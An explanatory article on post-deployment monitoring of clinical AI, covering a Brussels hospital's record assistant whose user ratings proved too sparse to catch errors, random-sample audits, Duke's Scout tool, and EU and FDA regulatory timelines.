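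A model that helps patients can look as if it is failing. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk of organ failure, and doctors treat them early, preventing half of the cases. Only 20 patients have organ failure, so in a routine check the model appears to overstate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then adjusts the model to predict 20%, similar patients may fall below the cut-off for early treatment and lose the care that was protecting them. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. A randomised comparison solves this problem, because the patients treated without the model's help show the original risk.

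### Why monitoring can't rest on volunteers

Hospitals have to keep checking a language model after launch, even if it passed every earlier test. Vendors release new versions, hospitals change their prompts, and the documents the model searches change, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out. The paper suggests limited rollouts with stopping rules set in advance.

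The easiest way to monitor a model is to ask its users. Griot and colleagues tried this at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Their assistant, built into the hospital's Epic record system, answers questions about a patient using the open model Qwen3-235B, which runs on the hospital's own server. Doctors could rate each answer, choose a reason and add a comment.

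| | One-month pilot | Hospital-wide, May to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |

The pilot doctors were volunteers who knew that others were watching the results, and Griot and colleagues think this explains why they were more willing to rate answers. Once the tool became routine, the share of answers rated fell to about a sixth of its former level. If 2% of the roughly 20,000 answers contained a serious error, there would be about 400 errors, and the team would learn of about four if users rated those answers no more often than others.

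Users probably report bad answers more readily than good ones, but only if they notice them. In the pilot, the most common reason for a negative rating was that the assistant had left something out. A doctor can spot an omission only by already knowing the patient or by reading the record, which is the work the assistant is supposed to save. The ratings are also hard to interpret. One doctor gave a positive rating but commented that the assistant had not accurately copied the details of an eye operation. The one answer marked as a hallucination said that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not yet in the notes.

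The ratings can't show how often the assistant is wrong, and Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved. They report that more than half of the users were active at least weekly, but frequent use isn't evidence that the assistant is accurate.

They suggest checking a sample of conversations instead. If clinicians compared 300 randomly chosen answers with the patients' records and found no serious errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. At ten minutes an answer, that would take 50 hours, which a university hospital could manage every few months. They also suggest having a second model check for unsafe answers. That model would need testing too, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends a silent run for such models before hospitals rely on them.

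Random sampling is especially important for general assistants because nobody can test every use in advance. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that 2,635 users at Duke University's health system gave a record-search assistant called Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months, using 46,485 different prompts. Validating Scout on one task, such as finding smoking history, would have covered very little of this use. Yeh, Gao and colleagues recommend that oversight grow with the number of users. How well hospitals do this is mostly unknown; *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

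### What regulators require

Hospitals can't yet rely on the EU's AI Act to make vendors produce this evidence. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the European Parliament and *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety legislation.

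European medical device law already applies. Griot and colleagues notified the Belgian medicines agency of their assistant as an in-house device, under a provision that lets hospitals make devices for their own use if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management. They also prepared for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The US FDA's main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft. It advises manufacturers on managing AI devices over their lifetime and applying to sell them, but it is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, below its top priorities. It has finished one related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on how manufacturers can describe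 planned changes to an AI device when they apply to sell it. For now, a hospital that wants results from several independent sites should ask the vendor for them before signing the contract.
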